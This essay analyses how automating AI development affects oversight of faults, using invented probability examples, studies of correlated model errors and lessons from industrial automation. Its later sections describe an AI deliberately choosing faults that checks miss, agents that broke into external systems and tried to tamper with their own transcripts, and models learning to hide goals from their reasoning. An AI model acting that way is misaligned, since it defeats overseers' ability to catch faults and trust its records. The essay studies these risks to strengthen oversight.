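People can also draw the opposite conclusion from the same gaps. Developers who understand little of how they make their models may depend heavily on what they do understand. They may therefore have more reason to protect it, just as someone who can see with only one eye has more reason to protect that eye than someone with two good ones.

Redwood Research, in its review of the training runs in which OpenAI's graders read a model's reasoning, says that such errors naturally become more likely as developers hand large parts of AI development to AI systems, and that similar errors in riskier conditions "could be fatal". Faults already get through when people do most of the work. The averaging error in training libraries lasted for years, and Anthropic's error with reasoning text affected three models. Whether automation makes this much worse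 depends on how many of the faults people catch would otherwise be missed.

### How a fault gets through

A simple model makes the disagreement exact. Its numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that a change to the data, rewards or code contains a harmful fault, and that developers have three chances to catch it:

- *h* is the chance that someone who understands the change notices the fault.
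- *t* is the chance that a test or another automated tool finds it.
- *o* is the chance that someone notices the model behaving oddly and traces the fault before it does serious harm.

If the three checks miss faults independently of each other, the fault survives with probability

(1 − *h*)(1 − *t*)(1 − *o*)

If *h* = 0.3, *t* = 0.5 and *o* = 0.6, then 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 14 per cent of faults survive. If nobody understands the changes any more, *h* is 0 and 20 per cent survive, an increase of more than two fifths.

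A defender of the "nothing new" reply would say that *h* was never as high as 0.3. If *h* starts at 0.05, 19 per cent of faults survive at first and 20 per cent survive once it falls to 0. Losing human understanding increases the number of surviving faults by only about 5 per cent.

Setting *h* to 0 multiplies the number of surviving faults by 1/(1 − *h*). The less people understood beforehand, the smaller this factor is, so on this point the model supports the defender. The comparison with the one-eyed person works only if "what remains" includes the other checks, because human understanding matters more when those checks are weak. When *h* is 0.3, losing human understanding lets through 6 more faults in every 100 with the tools and observation assumed above, but only 0.3 more if tools and observation each catch 90 per cent.

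### What the reply holds fixed

The defender's calculation varies only *h*. But automation also lets developers make more changes, and it may weaken the tools if the same AI systems write both the code and the tests.

Suppose developers make 1,000 changes a month and one in 100 contains a harmful fault. In the table, *o* stays at 0.6 while the scenario changes one step after another. The eightfold increase matches Anthropic's figure for how much more code its engineers now ship.

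| Situation | Faults introduced a month | *h* | *t* | Share surviving | Faults surviving a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14% | 1.4 |
| Nobody understands the changes | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 20% | 2 |
| Developers also make eight times as many changes | 80 | 0 | 0.5 | 20% | 16 |
| The tools also share the author's blind spots | 80 | 0 | 0.2 | 32% | 25.6 |

If *h* had started at 0.05, the first row would show 1.9 surviving faults and the last row would not change. The total would rise to about 13 times its starting value, with very little of the increase due to the loss of human understanding. The defender can fairly attribute the rest to the volume of changes and the quality of the tools.

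However, understanding would also be more useful in the new conditions. At the start, people who catch 30 per cent of faults prevent 0.6 faults a month from surviving. In the last row, they would prevent 7.7 a month. This is the best version of the opposite argument, but it assumes that people can keep up with the number of changes. If they can study only as many changes as before, the share of faults they catch falls from 30 per cent to under 4 per cent, even if they are just as careful.

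### Checks that miss the same faults

The formula multiplies the three chances of a miss, which is correct only if the misses are independent. If two checks each catch half of all faults, 25 per cent get past both when their misses are independent, and 50 per cent when they miss the same faults.

Engineers had this problem long before language models. Some hoped to make software more reliable by having several people write the same program separately and taking a vote among the programs' outputs. Knight and Leveson's 1984 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this idea. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a missile-defence problem without discussing it with each other. Of these programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9 per cent of a million tests. But several programs failed on the same test far more often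 than expected by chance, and in some tests eight failed together. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest.

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choices. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and between more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

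Asking more models doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but wrong answers sometimes won the vote. People's mistakes may be less alike, at least in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people.

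Choosing the same wrong answer is different from overlooking the same bug, and the evidence on code is more mixed. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models write programs for standard exercises, then had models write tests for some of the faulty programs. Tests that the models wrote after the faulty code found about 14 per cent of the faults, while tests they wrote without it found 25 per cent. The researchers chose hard-to-detect faults, so a laboratory's tests may find many more. But the comparison suggests a model that has seen a mistake is more likely to write tests that miss it.

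In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two models review their own and each other's programs on 116 tasks, without running the code.

| Author of the program | Faulty programs | Repaired by the same model | Repaired by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 33 | 21 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 3 | 3 |

GPT-5.5 could repair most of its own faulty programs, which is evidence against a simple theory of shared blind spots. Claude repaired more of them, but it was also the better programmer. GPT-5.5 repaired no more of Claude's ten faulty programs than Claude did, and it broke 13 programs that had worked. The formula doesn't account for faults that a check introduces.

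Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had the same difficulty telling whether a second reviewer helped because it was a different model or because it was a better one. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7 per cent of 150 planted errors. Replacing one of them with a review by GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7 per cent, but the mixed pair was not clearly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4.

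Some models are far better than others at catching errors in their own work. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) describes models that converted programs from Python 2 to Python 3 and then reviewed the results. The two versions treat division differently, so 7/2 gives 3 in Python 2 and 3.5 in Python 3. Together, the models caught about 68 per cent of the cases in which they had changed what a program did. One model caught all of its own cases and another caught none. Several models with poor results correctly explained the difference between the versions but then said that the program's behaviour had not changed.

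*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports that tests written mainly by language models missed faults in people's programs much more often than faults in models' programs. The models' errors fell into a few tight clusters, while people's errors were spread widely. Tests aimed at those clusters could work well for AI-written code until a newer model makes different kinds of mistakes.

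### Which of the numbers anyone has measured

Researchers have measured *t* only for particular tools and tasks, and the results range from very low to very high. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that AI-written tests detected at most about 30 per cent of faults in AI-written code, even with a description of the intended behaviour and inputs that triggered the faults. When Amazon tested training software by comparing it with a trusted reference, it found nearly all the known silent faults. *t* could therefore fall from 0.5 to 0.2, but nobody has observed this at a laboratory.

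No one has published a measurement of *h* or *o* for AI development. Counts of review comments in open-source projects show only how much reviewers write. OpenAI's accounts of the goblins and the flattery describe two faults that people noticed and don't show how many they missed. Anthropic has reported how much more code it ships, but not how many harmful faults that code contains.

Chan and colleagues propose a way to fill part of this gap. A company would randomly sample AI-generated code, analyses and training logs, and record what kind of human review each had, which defects were found, and whether they were found during the review, afterwards or only once the work was in use. This would give a rough estimate of *h*, which would probably be too high because defects that nobody ever finds would not be counted. Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility as low to moderate, partly because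 people may disagree about what counts as a defect in an analysis.

### A growing need for oversight

The formula also treats all faults as equally harmful, whereas the oversight gap that Chan and colleagues describe depends partly on how much is at stake. That gap is between the need for oversight, which they call "oversight demand", and the ability to meet it, which they call "oversight capacity".

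Automation could reduce companies' capacity to check work just as more work and higher stakes increase the need for checking. Companies may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may be unable to follow results that use new mathematics. Even a company with enough capacity may not use all of it, because careful checking takes time and money.

Suppose that 1,000 changes a month need careful reading and the staff can read 400, which leaves a gap of 600. If the number of changes rises to 8,000 and the staff can now read only 300, the gap grows to 7,700. But if reliable tools can clear 95 per cent of those 8,000 changes, only 400 need a human reader and the gap shrinks to 100, even though the staff read less than before.

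Chan and colleagues list ways automation could improve or worsen oversight, but do not predict which effect will be larger. In the invented example, the result depends almost entirely on the tools and can't be predicted from the original gap of 600. Existing shortfalls in oversight therefore don't show that automation will make it worse, though they do mean that developers start with little margin for error.

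### Losing the skill to step in

Automation can leave people with a task that their daily work no longer prepares them for. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this in industrial plants where operators watch an automatic process and take over when it fails. Skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who only watches may become an inexperienced one. But she needs more skill than usual when she takes over, because something has gone wrong.

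Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a machine doesn't have that time to prepare. Automatic controls can also hide a fault by compensating for it until nobody can bring the process back under control. A bug in training code can stay hidden in a similar way, because the loss can keep falling even when the code calculates it incorrectly.

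The problem may take years to appear. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Today's AI engineers learned to debug training runs before AI systems did most of the coding. A laboratory that measured *h* could get reassuring results for as long as those engineers stayed. The formula also covers only whether someone catches a fault, and that person may still lack the skill to repair it.

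The comparison with industrial plants is limited because a plant operator may have seconds to prevent an explosion, whereas an engineer can usually stop a training run, study it for a week and restart from a checkpoint. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap. Stopping a large training run is simple but expensive, and engineers will do it only if they know that something is wrong.

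She also suggested remedies, such as letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or having them practise on simulators. Similarly, a laboratory could have engineers diagnose, without AI help, faults planted in small training runs. She warned that the most reliable automated systems may need the most investment in operator training, because people rarely have to intervene. Three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the problems remained. Neither paper measures how quickly a software engineer would lose the ability to debug a training run.

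### Mistakes and sabotage

In the model so far, every fault is an honest mistake. An AI system pursuing goals that nobody gave it might introduce a fault on purpose, and would then have reason to choose one that the checks are likely to miss.

Suppose there are four equally common kinds of fault, and checks miss 2, 5, 9 and 40 per cent of them respectively. Honest mistakes are spread evenly over all four kinds, so the checks miss 14 per cent of them on average. A saboteur who knows the checks will always choose the last kind and succeed 40 per cent of the time. A good record of catching mistakes is therefore weak evidence that the checks will catch sabotage. Observation may also miss a deliberate fault, because the fault need not cause any odd behaviour until it matters.

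Redwood Research thinks that current AI systems mainly try to do well in ways that training might check, and seem likely to overlook problems like the exposed reasoning text. Such a system has no plan to cause harm, but its faults would still build up where nobody checks.

No one has shown an AI system sabotaging the training of its successor at a laboratory, but there is evidence of related behaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents cybersecurity tasks to complete separately. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues, agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, broke into Hugging Face's systems and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Because the agents had been given hacking tasks, this is weak evidence of how often a coding agent would sabotage its work, but it is a reason to doubt that overseers can always trust agents' own records.

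Chan and colleagues suggest that companies test their defences against sabotage by instructing an AI system to subvert research in an isolated copy of their working environment, then counting how often their oversight detects the sabotage. The result would show how well the checks work against the methods that system tried, but not whether any system would attempt sabotage without being told to.

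Human understanding might help, because someone who knows why a change was needed can question any part of it that serves no purpose. But a capable system might give a convincing reason for that part. Nobody has tested in a real laboratory which outcome is more likely.

### Faults that pass to the next model

A fault that isn't fixed can pass to later models, because earlier models write training data, grade answers and increasingly write code for them. OpenAI's goblins spread partly through model outputs reused in training. Redwood Research is moderately concerned that this will make flaws hard to remove from future models. It estimates a roughly 3 per cent chance that OpenAI's grading error taught models to leave worrying things, such as goals of gaining power, out of their reasoning. If so, later models trained on their outputs could learn to do the same.

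The model can include inheritance. Suppose that ten new faults survive in each generation, and each existing fault passes to the next generation with probability *p*. The total eventually settles at

10 / (1 − *p*)

Each new model also gives developers another chance to find old faults, but if they run the same checks again, they will probably miss the faults they missed before. If *p* is 0.9, the total is 100. If the checks instead caught 86 per cent of inherited faults, as they do new ones in the starting example, *p* would be at most 0.14 and the total would be under 12, so inheritance would hardly matter.

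Developers can reduce *p* by using new kinds of checks, or by training on data that no earlier model has influenced. The second option is becoming harder as synthetic text makes up more of the corpus. An inherited fault might also make a model worse at reviewing its successor, which would lower *t* and let more new faults through. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors, but they don't claim that anyone has observed this.

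### If automated checks improve faster

Automation could turn out well if automated checks improve faster than the number of changes grows. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents will replace human inspection. It recommends that several independent reviewing agents, possibly based on different models, all have to approve a change, so that others can catch what one misses.

In the invented example, developers could make eight times as many changes, understand none of them, and still keep surviving faults at the original 1.4 a month if their tools caught 95.6 per cent of faults. Five unrelated checks that each catch half the faults would be enough, since together they would miss one in 32. Developers would need only one more such check each time the number of changes doubled, and fewer checks if AI systems made fewer mistakes than people. This is a strong reply to the argument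 from volume, but it depends on the checks being unrelated. *The End of Code Review* concedes that an agent may overlook the vulnerabilities that its own model family tends to produce.

Safety engineers have long known that this condition is hard to verify. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently at the extreme reliability life-critical software requires. A laboratory may not need such reliability for most of its code, but it might for a change that affects a very capable model.

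Two checks are less likely to miss the same fault if they rely on different sources of information. A model reviewing another model's code may repeat its mistake. Running the code and comparing its output with a trusted reference can reveal a mistake that both models overlooked. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) recommends basing AI reviews on specifications written by people. According to the paper, none of the studies it reviewed had directly measured the failures that an AI author and an AI reviewer share when they work without such specifications. People would still need enough understanding to write the specifications.

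OpenAI built a scanner that detects when a model's reasoning is exposed to graders. Redwood thinks it may reliably prevent this error, which people had missed in several models. But OpenAI knew to look for the error because people had already decided that graders should not read the reasoning. A laboratory could test how well its checks catch faults its staff haven't thought of by having outsiders plant some and measuring what share gets past every check. This would avoid assuming that the checks are independent.
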